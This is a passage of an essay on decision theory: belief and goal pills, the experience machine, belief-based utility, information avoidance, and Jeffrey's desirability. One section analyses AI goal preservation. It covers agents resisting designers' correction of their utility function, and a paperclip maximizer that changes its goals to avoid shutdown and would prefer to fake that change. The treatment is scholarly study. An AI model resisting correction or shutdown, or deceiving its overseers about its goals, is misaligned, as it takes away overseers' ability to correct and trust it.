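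The allegory shows that an agent can aim at something outside its head, but it doesn't show that such an agent is easy to build. A designer has to make sure the robot's model keeps matching the real inventory, which is difficult if the robot can interfere with its own sensors.

### Can people choose only between states of mind?

A more careful version of the philosophers' argument applies to people. The outside world affects your decisions only through your mind. If two worlds put your mind in the same state, you would decide the same way in both. So, the argument goes, you can only choose between states of mind, and a utility function has to score experiences rather than external events. On this view, someone who says they would die to save others must expect a burst of satisfaction before they die that outweighs the rest of their life.

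The premise is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because the present mind that does the calculation is different from the future mind that appears in each predicted outcome. The inputs to the calculation must all be in the present mind, but they can be predictions about anything. An agent can predict how much pleasure it will feel, how many people will be alive or how many of them will have ice cream, and score the outcome on any of these. The agent in the medical example predicts its friend's health and does not need to predict its own state of mind. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions hold equally well for all these utility functions.

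This reply shows that it is coherent to care about the outside world, but not that people do. Suppose your best friend is dying and you must choose between two pills. If your friend swallows the first, he will live, but you will be convinced for the rest of your life that he died, and you will never meet again. If you swallow the second, he will die and you will be convinced that he is well. Someone who cared only about their own later experiences would choose the second pill, but many people would presumably choose the first.

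A defender of the experience view could say that people choose the first pill to avoid a moment of terrible guilt before the second takes effect. That might be true of some people. But the guilt would have to outweigh decades of grief, and it is odd that someone who cared only about experiences would feel so guilty about a death they were about to forget. Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a lifetime of pleasant illusions, is a better-known test of the same kind.

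### When a false belief helps

An agent with a goal in the world may still take a pill that gives it a false belief, if the belief makes the goal more likely to be met. Suppose treatment A requires the agent to give its friend a course of injections, and the agent's hands shake because it is afraid of failing. The 0.62 chance of a cure already accounts for the shaking. A pill that made the agent certain of success would steady its hands and raise the chance to 0.7. The agent should then take the pill, even though it knows the certainty would be unjustified.

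The same calculation with these numbers gives the pill a value of 0.7 − 0.62 = 0.08. That value comes from what the false belief does for the friend, and the comfort of being certain adds nothing. If certainty made the agent careless about later doses, the agent would have to subtract the resulting harm. False confidence is most likely to be worth having in a task that depends on nerve and allows few decisions along the way, such as a penalty kick. It is more dangerous in a long project where someone has to notice and correct problems.

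### Pills that change the goal

A *goal pill* is an imagined pill that changes what the agent wants. Suppose one would make the agent equally happy whether or not its friend recovers, so that both outcomes have a utility of 1. Unlike the belief pill, this pill wouldn't deceive the agent, which would know that its friend was probably going to die but wouldn't mind.

After taking the pill, the agent would be certain to get a utility of 1, but it judges the pill by the utility function it has now. It refuses because it would no longer have any reason to treat its friend, whose chance of recovery would fall to 0.1. On the forum LessWrong, erratio uses the example of Gandhi being offered a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want his future self to harm people.

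The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro generalizes this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), predicting that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In a 2008 talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he describes an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. The changed agent would work against its original goal. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to guard its goal, whatever that goal is.

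Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. In their model, the agent chooses two things at every step, an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less by a constant factor γ. If γ is 0.9, the highest possible total is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface, which lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They compare three kinds of agent:

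- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. It uses the bug, because this guarantees a total of 10 however badly it plays.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself. It is indifferent to the bug and might use it by accident.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future with its present utility function and correctly predicts how its changed self would act. It sees that it would stop trying to win at chess, so it leaves the bug alone.

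Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original utility function, in all the situations that actually arise. It may rewrite its own code to run faster, but not in a way that makes it worse at its original goal. The drawback is that it will also resist if its designers want to correct a mistake in the utility function.

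#### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

The realistic agent judges the future by its present goal because Everitt and colleagues defined it that way. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires this. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but they argue that an agent never fails to take the means to a goal it has by dropping that goal. Before the agent drops the goal, it has not yet failed to take those means, and afterwards it no longer has the goal.

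Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will stop wanting to do it after the first day unless she presses a button. On this view, leaving the button alone isn't irrational. A critic replied in an online discussion of the paper that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue then and can see that it won't be unless she keeps wanting it.

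The critic seems right about Marian if she simply wants the wall to be blue. A white wall is then worse by her present utility function, whatever she thinks of it later. But she might want the wall to be blue only if she still wants that when the time comes, just as someone who books a restaurant table doesn't want to be made to eat if they lose their appetite. A utility function can represent either desire, but only the first gives her a reason to press the button. Decision theory doesn't determine which of the two she should have, so whether an agent preserves its goal depends partly on what kind of goal it starts with.

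### When an agent should accept a new goal

Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal will sometimes agree to change it. Omohundro's talk includes three cases he considers odd. An agent might have a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the agent for storing a different function. It might delete part of a very large utility function to save memory. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge and let its enemies know, to deter them from attacking. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds less exotic cases, in which a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, or a defeated one might agree to a partial change of goals to avoid destruction.

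Miller and colleagues think that such cases could be common. They agree that an agent should change its utility function only if it expects the change to be better by its current utility function. But they argue that changing its behavior alone may not be enough, because other agents may respond to the utility function itself. In their starkest example, a villain who can check the agent's values with a brain scanner threatens to destroy everything it values unless it comes to value something else.

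An agent can also gain by changing its own values when it needs someone to trust its promises. Suppose an agent gains 10 units of utility if Alice cooperates, and has promised her a reward that would reduce its utility by 3. Once she has cooperated, the agent does better by withholding the reward. Alice can see this in advance, so she doesn't cooperate and the agent gets nothing. If the agent could give itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, and Alice could see that it had, she would trust it and cooperate. The agent would then end up with 10 − 3 = 7 units by its *original* utility function.

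The main story is about a machine that wants only to make paperclips. Its programmers become afraid of it and consider turning it off. It could promise to look after them, but it realizes that it would break the promise as soon as it was safe, and that they probably know this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. It would prefer to fake the change, but it thinks they would probably notice.

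The examples of the brain scanner, Alice and the nervous programmers don't contradict the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, because they violate its assumption that an agent's self-modifications affect the world only through its actions. Miller and colleagues therefore expect an agent to keep its goal if it is much more powerful than everyone else, or if nobody can tell what its goal is.

Two agents can also gain by trading goals. In a reply to erratio, a reader describes Alex, who is good at painting but values music, and Beth, who is good at composing but values paintings. If they swapped goals, Alex would paint and Beth would compose, and there would be more of what each originally wanted.

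A series of such changes can end badly even if each one looks worthwhile at the time. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip-maximizer and a thumbtack-maximizer that form an alliance and each adopt a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks from cooperating outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip-maximizer now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, even though each change was an improvement by the utility function it had at the time. It could have protected itself by making the first change conditional on never accepting a later one that was worse by its original goal, but a partner might then have trusted it less.

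### Changing desires to fit the world

All of these agents judge a new goal by what it would do for the old one. A person might instead ask whether the change would be good for *them*. On the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, someone's life goes better when the world is the way they want it to be, and they can achieve this by changing either the world or their desires. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks these two options are not equally reasonable. His example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests, or take a pill that would make her permanently prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent, even though he accepts that she would be equally well off either way.

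Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, disagrees. He finds it hard to see how Faith's self-interest could favor one case over the other if she would be just as well off in both. He suspects that the example is persuasive because of three distractions: people dislike mind-altering pills, Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for years, and being an astronaut seems like a greater achievement.

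He removes these distractions in the case of Riesen, who has to paint his house white or gray. Riesen has never cared about house colors. He now prefers white but would come to prefer gray if he thought about it longer, and he will be happy with whichever he chooses. Heathwood thinks it makes no difference to Riesen's interests whether he picks white now or keeps thinking and picks gray. If so, it isn't generally a mistake to do something that will change your preference and then satisfy the new one.

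Dorsey's view relies on the principle that an act can't be justified by preferences that exist only because of that act. Heathwood's last case challenges this principle. Steven lives in the cold city of Fargo and will stay there. He is severely depressed and doesn't care about the weather, now or in the future. Two drugs would cure him, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other would make him prefer warm weather. He should surely take the first drug, and the only reason to choose it over the second is a preference that the drug would create.

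Heathwood's argument is persuasive about Riesen and Steven, but it depends on a particular theory of well-being. He points out that on a view Henry Sidgwick described, a person's future good is what they would desire *now* if they could foresee everything accurately. On that view, Faith would be better off as an astronaut because that is what she wants when she chooses.

Heathwood's conclusion also doesn't give the agent in the medical example a reason to take the goal pill. Riesen probably wants a white house only because he expects to like it, so a gray house that he likes is just as good. The agent, however, doesn't want its friend to recover just to have a satisfied desire. If Heathwood is right, the agent might be as well off taking the pill and losing its friend as it would be if the friend recovered. But its own well-being was never its goal, so it can accept everything he says about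 prudence and still refuse the pill.

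## The view that beliefs and experiences are part of what is valued

The agent in the medical example can easily refuse the belief pill because its utility function doesn't include its own state of mind. A real person waiting for news of a friend would presumably also want to stop worrying. Some economists therefore add hope, dread and pride to the things people value, alongside events in the world. Hedonists go further, holding that only experience matters in itself.

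### Hedonism and the experience machine

Hedonism about well-being is the theory that only pleasure and pain make someone's life go better or worse for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* classes it as a mental-state theory, a theory that nothing can be good or bad for you unless it affects your consciousness. Hedonists accept that winning a Nobel Prize is good for the winner, but only because it leads to experiences such as pleasure. Another mental-state theory is that people are better off when they *believe* they are getting what they want, whether or not they are.

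These theories are about what is good for a person, and someone who accepts one of them can still make sacrifices for others. Psychological hedonism is the separate claim that people are motivated only by pleasure and pain. Suppose the agent were like this, and its pleasure depended only on how confident it was that its friend had recovered. Its utility would then be that credence. The belief pill guarantees a credence of 1 and treatment A gives an average of 0.62, so the agent would take the pill and leave its friend with a 0.1 chance of recovery. This would not be a mistake, because the pill achieves the agent's only goal.

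Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked whether people care only about experience. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Most readers say they would not plug in for life. For decades, many philosophers took this to refute hedonism because they thought the best explanation of why people want contact with reality is that it is valuable in itself.

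Experiments have made that explanation less certain. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who read Nozick's scenario, 66 (84%) preferred reality, but about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored the scenario's terms.

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by telling people that they were already in a machine and could leave. When their real life was described as unpleasant, only 3 of 24 chose reality. In a neutral version, 59% still chose to stay in the machine. When Smith put a similar question to a broader group in two countries, 71% chose to stay. These results suggest that many people prefer whatever life they already have. To reduce this bias, Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, and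 55% thought he should choose the machine.

Löhr (2018) also noted in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that some people who refuse the machine would advise a stranger to enter it, and found that professional philosophers were only slightly more consistent across scenarios than everyone else.

Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill in 2018, and the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the two cases are not comparable, because the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. That difference may explain the result, since people who mind losing touch with the world more than they mind artificial pleasure should find the pill more acceptable. This pill is also quite unlike the belief pill, because someone who took it would still know whether their friend had died.

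*Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) defends the older reading of Nozick's case. Rowland asked people to compare two equally pleasurable lives for a stranger, one real and one in a machine. More than 90% said the stranger should choose the real one. The survey had a serious flaw, because it did not let people answer that the lives were equally good. Still, if people who held that view had picked at random, they would have split about evenly, so the lopsided result suggests that most people gave reality at least a little weight.

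Philosophers who study well-being discard some answers that help show what people value. One person in Weijers's survey refused the machine, saying "I can't because I have responsibilities to others". The answer does not address what would be good for that person, and Nozick had asked readers to set such duties aside. But a utility function represents everything that motivates an agent, including duty, so the answer suggests that this person cares about something beyond their own experience. Together, the experiments fit a mixed view better than pure hedonism or complete indifference to experience. Many people care about both their own experience and other things, and the weights seem to depend on how the choice is described.

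### From outcomes to pairs of outcomes and beliefs

The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proposed a theory of this mixed kind in 2001. In a lecture on the theory, *From Psychological to Perceptual Expected Utility Theory* (2011), Caplin explains that the formal change is small. In the standard theory, an agent chooses between lotteries whose prizes are outcomes. In the new one, each prize is a pair (p, θ), where p is the probability the agent gave to the good outcome beforehand and θ is what happened. For example, the pair (0.5, recovery) means that the agent gave its friend even odds of recovering, and the friend then recovered. If the agent's preferences between lotteries over these pairs satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, there is a function u(p, θ) whose expected value the agent maximizes.

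*Belief-based utility* is utility that depends partly on what an agent believes. In the simplest version for the medical example, the agent's utility is 1 if the friend recovers and 0 otherwise, plus *w* times its credence in the recovery. *w* measures how much the agent cares about being hopeful, compared with the recovery itself.

| | Chance of recovery | Average credence | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
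| Treatment A, no pill | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 + 0.62w |
| Treatment A, then the pill | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 + w |
| The pill instead of treatment | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 + w |

Once the agent has given treatment A and can do nothing more, the pill is worth 0.38w, so an agent with any positive w will take it. Taking the pill instead of giving the treatment also adds 0.38w, but it lowers the friend's chance of recovery by 0.52. The agent does this only if w is greater than 0.52 / 0.38, or about 1.37. Such an agent would rather be wrongly certain that its friend will recover than have its friend recover when it was certain that wouldn't happen. With w = 0.5, the agent would treat its friend first and then take the pill.

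The pill is less attractive if the agent can try a second treatment when A fails. An agent that stays alert has a 0.81 chance of saving its friend and an average credence of 0.81. It takes the pill only if 0.62 + w is greater than 0.81 + 0.81w, which means w must be greater than 1.

Belief pills are also an unusual case in Caplin's theory. When an agent forms its beliefs from evidence, a credence of 0.62 in recovery comes with a 0.62 chance of recovery, but the pill combines a credence of 1 with a chance of 0.1. Caplin includes such combinations in his set of lotteries and notes that people cannot produce them by themselves, although someone else might be able to. We need thought experiments like the pill to ask which of these combinations an agent prefers.

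### Why some agents avoid news

Caring about hope doesn't by itself make an agent want or avoid news it can't use. If the agent has already given treatment A, a test that identifies the strain will move its credence in recovery to 0.9 or 0.2, but its expected credence is still 0.62, so the expected value of the belief term is 0.62w with or without the test.

This changes if the agent's utility is not a straight line in its credence. Suppose the belief term is w times the *square root* of the credence. Without the test it is worth √0.62 × w, or about 0.787w. With the test, its expected value is

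(0.6 × √0.9 + 0.4 × √0.2) × w ≈ 0.748w

so the agent would rather not know. The square root rises more slowly as credence increases, which makes bad news hurt more than good news helps. Falling from 0.62 to 0.2 costs about 0.340w, while rising from 0.62 to 0.9 gains only about 0.161w. An agent that hates suspense might have a curve that bends the other way. If its belief term is w times the square of its credence, the test raises the expected value from 0.384w to 0.502w, and the agent will want the news even though it can't act on it.

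An agent with the square-root term might also refuse information that would help its friend. Suppose the agent has not yet treated anyone, but treatment B raises the chance of curing strain 2 only from 0.2 to 0.25. Testing first and switching to B for strain 2 raises the friend's overall chance of a cure by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, but lowers the expected belief term from 0.787w to 0.769w. If w is greater than about 1.1, the agent prefers to give A without testing. In the original example, B cures 80% of strain 2 cases, so even a strain 2 result leaves the agent more hopeful than before, and it takes the test.

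Caplin shows how the same aversion can arise when hope matters more in some outcomes than in others. A person has probability p of escaping an incurable disease that would begin in ten years. If they turn out to be healthy, their utility is αp + (1 − α), and if they turn out to be ill, it is βp. The weights α and β measure how much hope matters to them in each case. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

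p(αp + 1 − α) + (1 − p)βp = (α − β)p² + (1 − α + β)p

This curve bends upward if α is greater than β, and the person wants to know whether they have the disease. If β is greater, they prefer not to know. Suppose their chance of escaping the disease is 0.5 and a perfect test is available. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.5, remaining in doubt has an expected utility of 0.55 and taking the test has 0.5. Swapping the two weights lowers the expected utility of remaining in doubt to 0.45, so the person takes the test. People therefore avoid the test if they value hope more when it turns out to be false than when it turns out to be true, perhaps because it was the only comfort they would get.

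Fear can also affect what people do about a danger. Caplin's model of a health warning uses Kim Witte's idea that such warnings can backfire. In the model, fear equals the risk multiplied by how much attention the person pays to it, and taking precautions increases that attention. Suppose attention rises by half. If precautions reduce the risk from 10% to 2%, fear falls by 70%. If they reduce it only to 8%, fear rises by 20%, because 1.5 × 8 is 12. In the second case, a more alarming message makes precautions even less attractive, although it has not misled anyone about the risk.

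### Beliefs that are good to have

Caplin's agents care about their beliefs but still form them from evidence. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, ask what would happen if beliefs adjusted to make life as pleasant as possible. They think the usual defense of accurate beliefs is somewhat inconsistent, because it assumes that people care enough about the future to plan for it but get no pleasure now from expecting it to go well. If people do get such pleasure, accurate beliefs may not give them the best lives.

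In the model, a person acts on their beliefs, and their happiness at any time is the expected utility that they calculate from those beliefs. Well-being is this happiness averaged over their life, with the true probabilities deciding what actually happens to them. When someone makes a choice in one period and experiences the result in the next, and the two periods count equally,

well-being = ½ × (anticipated utility) + ½ × (true expected utility)

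Optimal beliefs are the ones that maximize this quantity. The person cannot believe in something impossible, such as winning a lottery without a ticket. Brunnermeier and Parker also assume that the process is unconscious, since people who knew about their bias could work out the true probabilities.

Suppose the agent in the medical example can deceive itself about its friend's strain but not about the cure rates, and again cares only about recovery. The evidence gives strain 1 a probability of 0.6. An honest agent gives treatment A and has a well-being of 0.62. An agent that has made itself certain of strain 1 also gives A but anticipates a 0.9 chance of success, so its well-being is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.62 = 0.76. The delusion leaves the actual chance of recovery at 0.62 because it does not change the treatment.

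Now suppose the evidence gives strain 1 a probability of only 0.45. Treatment B then has a 0.575 chance of success, and treatment A has a 0.515 chance.

| Belief | Treatment | Anticipated chance | True chance | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly strain 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.515 | 0.7075 |
| Certainly strain 2 | B | 0.8 | 0.575 | 0.6875 |

The optimal belief is now that the friend certainly has strain 1. This belief leads the agent to choose A, the worse treatment, because A offers more to look forward to.

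Brunnermeier and Parker show that when a decision is a matter of degree, such as how much to save, at least a little optimism usually leaves the agent better off, because small departures from the best decision do little harm. Suppose that overestimating one's chances by x adds x units of pleasant anticipation but reduces well-being by 5x² units by distorting the decision. An error of 0.01 then gains 0.01 and loses only 0.0005. The best error is 0.1, which gains 0.1 and loses 0.05. An error of 0.3 gains 0.3 but loses 0.45, so the agent would be better off with no error.

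In their model of investment, people take more risk than accurate beliefs would justify, or even bet in the opposite direction. They may also buy assets that, like lottery tickets, lose money on average but have a small chance of a huge payoff. These predictions match familiar behavior, but many other theories also predict that people will be overconfident or buy lottery tickets. Stronger evidence would come from studies that compare people's beliefs with their actual risks and show that people avoid information that would correct those beliefs.

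### Testing for Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an incurable inherited brain disorder that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene expansion that causes it, and since 1993 a blood test has been able to show whether they have it. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) analyzed data on 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test when they joined the study. Researchers interviewed them about every nine months for up to ten years. At each visit, the participants estimated their own chance of carrying the expansion, and an investigator examined them for signs of the disease but did not tell them the result.

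Only about 7% took the test during the study. The laboratory's fee of $200 to $300 does not seem to have been the main obstacle. When asked why they had not taken the test, 60% said that preferring to live with uncertainty was an important reason, while 20% said this of the cost and 8% of the time required. Testing was almost as rare among Canadians, who had less reason to worry about losing insurance.

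Many participants were also far too optimistic about their risk. Those with few signs of the disease put it at about 40% on average, when it was about 50%. As the true risk rose toward 100%, the average estimate rose only to just over 50%. Among untested people whom the investigator considered certain to have the disease, 11% said there was no chance they carried the expansion.

People at intermediate risk acted in line with this optimism. They retired at the same rate as people who knew that they did not carry the expansion, while people who knew that they did carry it were more than twice as likely to retire. If those at intermediate risk had planned for both possibilities, their retirement rate should have been between the two.

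Oster and colleagues explain all this with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model. Being healthy and having planned for it is worth 1, and being ill and having planned for it is worth 0. Someone who becomes ill after planning for health loses a further Ω. Anticipation has a weight of δ. An untested person can believe that they are healthy and enjoy the full δ, while a tested person has to accept the result. For someone who would otherwise live as if healthy, the value of the test is

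p(Ω − δ) − C

where p is the true risk and C is the cost of testing. If p = 0.5 and Ω = 0.3, the test is worth 0.15 before costs to someone who gets nothing from anticipation. With δ = 0.25 it is worth only 0.025, so a small inconvenience could put them off. If δ is greater than 0.3, they will refuse even a free test. The formula also explains why people with more signs of the disease were more likely to take the test, since its value rises with p whenever Ω is greater than δ.

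Another possible explanation is that Huntington's disease damages brain regions that people need to recognize their own impairments, as Klinowski and Paulsen (2013) point out in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*. In other studies, patients overestimated their own abilities but judged other people's accurately. Some carriers of the gene remained unaware of their symptoms even though they knew their test results, which the optimal expectations model doesn't predict. The model predicts that the share of people who report no risk never rises as the true risk rises, but in Oster and colleagues' data it was highest among the people with the most visible symptoms.

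This objection seriously weakens the evidence about beliefs. The largest errors came from the people whose judgment the disease was most likely to have damaged, while people with few symptoms were off by only about ten percentage points. Oster and colleagues also considered a simpler model, in which people hold accurate beliefs but dread bad news, and rejected it partly because the participants' beliefs were so inaccurate. If brain damage explains much of that inaccuracy, the simpler model becomes more plausible.

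But brain damage cannot explain why so many people without the expansion avoided the test, or why most participants said they preferred uncertainty. People avoid other medical information too. Oster and colleagues cite a 2008 study in Malawi by Rebecca Thornton, in which about 20% of people did not collect their HIV test results even though they would have been paid to. The evidence that some people avoid bad news is therefore stronger than the evidence that they choose comforting beliefs.

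### Do people believe what they want to be true?

Laboratory experiments can test this in people without a disease that might affect their judgment. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) asked participants to guess which of two urns, X or Y, a computer had selected after showing them the color of one ball from that urn. The urns came from one of two carts with different mixtures of balls, and participants did not know which cart, so the same color could be evidence for X or for Y. In some rounds both urns paid the same, and in others X paid more, which gave participants a reason to hope for X.

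When X paid more, the average reported probability of X rose by 1.7 percentage points. The effect depended on how people reasoned. More than 60% of participants roughly followed probability theory by averaging over the two carts, and their estimates rose by only 0.5 points. About 17% considered only the cart that best fitted the ball they had seen, and their estimates rose by 8.4 points. Wishful thinking may therefore influence people more if they settle on a single explanation.

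Earlier experiments gave mixed results. According to Qiao, Guy Mayraz found in 2011 that randomly assigned payoffs made people think favorable outcomes were more likely, but Kai Barron found no clear bias toward good news in 2021. Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking in 2024 when people faced losses but not when they faced gains. In 2022, Christoph Drobner found that people interpreted evidence optimistically when they did not expect to learn the truth soon, and neutrally when they expected to learn it at once. This result fits the idea of anticipation especially well, because someone who is about to learn the truth has little time to enjoy a false hope.

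Wishful thinking does not show that people value their beliefs. In Qiao's model, utility depends only on which urn the computer selected, and the payoff distorts how people read the evidence. Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, do give beliefs a utility, which may come from emotional comfort or acceptance by a group. An agent weighs this utility against the effort of moving away from its earlier beliefs, which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose, for example, that full confidence in the friend's recovery is worth 1 unit more than none, and the agent's starting credence is 0.62. The best compromise is then a credence of about 0.82. Their simulations broadly reproduce confirmation bias and attitude polarization, in which opposing views move further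 apart. The theory could therefore explain these patterns, though the simulations don't establish that it is the right explanation.

### Writing beliefs into the outcome

A defender of the standard view can accept nearly everything in Caplin and Leahy's theory by describing outcomes more fully. If the agent cares about hope, then "the friend recovers after a month of dread" and "the friend recovers after a month of calm" are different outcomes. The function u(p, θ) gives each a fixed score. Learning the strain changes which of these outcomes the agent will get, but not how much the agent values any of them. Caplin and Leahy built their theory this way, by applying expected utility theory to a larger set of outcomes.

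The reply is correct, but it gives up the claim that learning matters only as a guide to action. An agent with belief-based utility may enjoy or suffer from hearing a test result. Good's proof that free information never hurts in expectation assumes that an act has the same utility in a given state whether or not the agent looked first. That assumption fails here, so an agent can avoid useful information without being confused. Similarly, good news and belief pills bring an agent no closer to its goal only if the goal lies entirely outside its own mind, which the axioms of decision theory don't require.

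Counting beliefs and experiences as part of what is valued also makes the theory harder to test. Someone who refuses a free medical test might dread the result, enjoy suspense or just dislike needles, and a suitable utility function can represent any of these. Brunnermeier and Parker mention work by Caplin and Leahy, and by Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler, that shows how anticipation makes it harder for economists to infer preferences from choices about information.

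Brunnermeier and Parker's own theory is harder to reconcile with the standard view. Their agents also have fixed utility functions, so learning doesn't change what they value, but their values affect their beliefs. This violates Binmore's principle that an agent's beliefs should not depend on its preferences. In the example with a 0.45 chance of strain 1, the agent gives treatment A because it is sure of strain 1, and it is sure because that belief gives it the most to look forward to. Including the agent's confidence in a finer description of the outcomes would not make that confidence a response to the evidence.

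## The view that everything an agent values shifts when it learns

Caplin and Leahy changed which things have a utility, but they still assumed that some of these things have fixed utilities and that everything else gets its value from them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey did without this assumption in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He treated acts, states and consequences as propositions and gave each proposition a single number, its *desirability*, which measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms soon afterwards. How welcome a piece of news is depends on what the agent already believes, so nearly every desirability changes whenever the agent learns something.

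### Acts, states and consequences as propositions

Savage's theory requires a sharp distinction between states and consequences. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, points out that this distinction depends on who is deciding. Flooding in low-lying areas is a state of the world for someone buying a house but a consequence for someone making environmental policy.

Savage also requires each consequence to be equally valuable in every state, and the states to be independent of the act. Bradley shows how easily a decision about health insurance can violate both conditions. Money may matter more to people when they are ill, and insured people may take less care of their health. Redescribing the decision can fix either problem, but it is hard to satisfy all of Savage's conditions at once, because some require finer descriptions and others require coarser ones.

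Savage's agent must also rank every possible function from states to consequences. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a defense of Jeffrey and Bolker's approach, gives the example of an act that causes nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions it thinks could be true. For Jeffrey, an act is a proposition the agent can make true at will, such as "my friend receives treatment A".

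If S₁, S₂ and so on are possibilities of which exactly one is true, the desirability of X is

V(X) = Σ_i P(S_i | X) × V(X and S_i)

For "the friend receives A", with recovery valued at 1 and non-recovery at 0, the formula gives 0.62, the same as the expected utility. But the formula also assigns values to the strains, which Savage's theory does not. Suppose a doctor will choose the treatment, and the agent thinks A and B are equally likely whatever the strain. Then "the friend has strain 1" has a desirability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, and "the friend has strain 2" has a desirability of 0.5, so the agent would rather hear that it is strain 1.

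Bolker's main axiom is that "X or Y" ranks between X and Y when the two can't both be true. News that the friend will get one of the treatments is less welcome than news of A and more welcome than news of B. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, notes that Bolker's axiom is much weaker than the independence axiom, which covers mixtures of options in any proportions. In Jeffrey's theory, X and Y keep the relative probabilities the agent actually gives them.

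### What happens when the agent learns the strain

After the agent learns E, its credence in S given X is its old credence in S given both X and E. The formula therefore makes the new desirability of X equal to the old desirability of "X and E". If the agent learns that the friend has strain 2, the desirability of "the friend receives A" falls from 0.62 to 0.2.

Jeffrey usually gave certainties a desirability of 0, because hearing something you already know is not news. On that scale we also have to subtract the old desirability of E:

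V_new(X) = V(X and E) − V(E)

In the example, the agent's overall chance of good news is 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.56, so the zero is at 0.56 before the agent learns the strain. Learning that it is strain 1 moves the zero to 0.62, and learning that it is strain 2 moves the zero to 0.50.

| Proposition | Before | After learning "strain 1" | After learning "strain 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend receives A | 0.06 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
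| The friend receives B | −0.06 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| The friend recovers | 0.44 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The friend does not recover | −0.56 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

Even the friend's recovery, the only thing this agent cares about, has a different desirability in each column. Recovery is better news when the friend has strain 2 because the agent then has less reason to expect it. Once the agent is certain that the friend has recovered, the desirability of recovery falls to 0.

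Jeffrey concluded that nobody can desire something they already believe to be true. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) compares this with Socrates' claim in the *Symposium* that people desire only what they lack. Someone who is almost sure of surviving the day will not be excited to hear that they will, though they would be devastated to hear the opposite.

### A change of value or a change of scale?

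Recovery scores exactly 1 more than non-recovery in every column of the table, so learning the strain moved the zero point without changing the difference between them. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, therefore thinks it is pointless to argue about whether to subtract V(E), just as it would be pointless to argue about whether Celsius or Fahrenheit is the correct temperature scale.

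Each scale suits a different way of thinking about value. Suppose two unrelated pieces of good fortune are worth $5 each to you, and you already have one of them. You would pay $5 for the other, which fits the scale that subtracts. But you would be as happy to learn that you had both as to receive $10, which fits the scale that doesn't subtract.

A defender of fixed utility can use the same idea to accept Jeffrey's whole theory. Call a proposition a *world* if it is so specific that it settles every question. A world can come about in only one way, so its desirability does not depend on the agent's probabilities. Schwarz calls the desirabilities of worlds the agent's basic values. The desirability of any other proposition is then the average of the basic values of the worlds where it is true, weighted by their probabilities. Learning changes these probabilities but not the basic values. On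 this reading, Jeffrey's desirabilities are expected utilities, so we should expect learning to change them.

### When there are no most specific propositions

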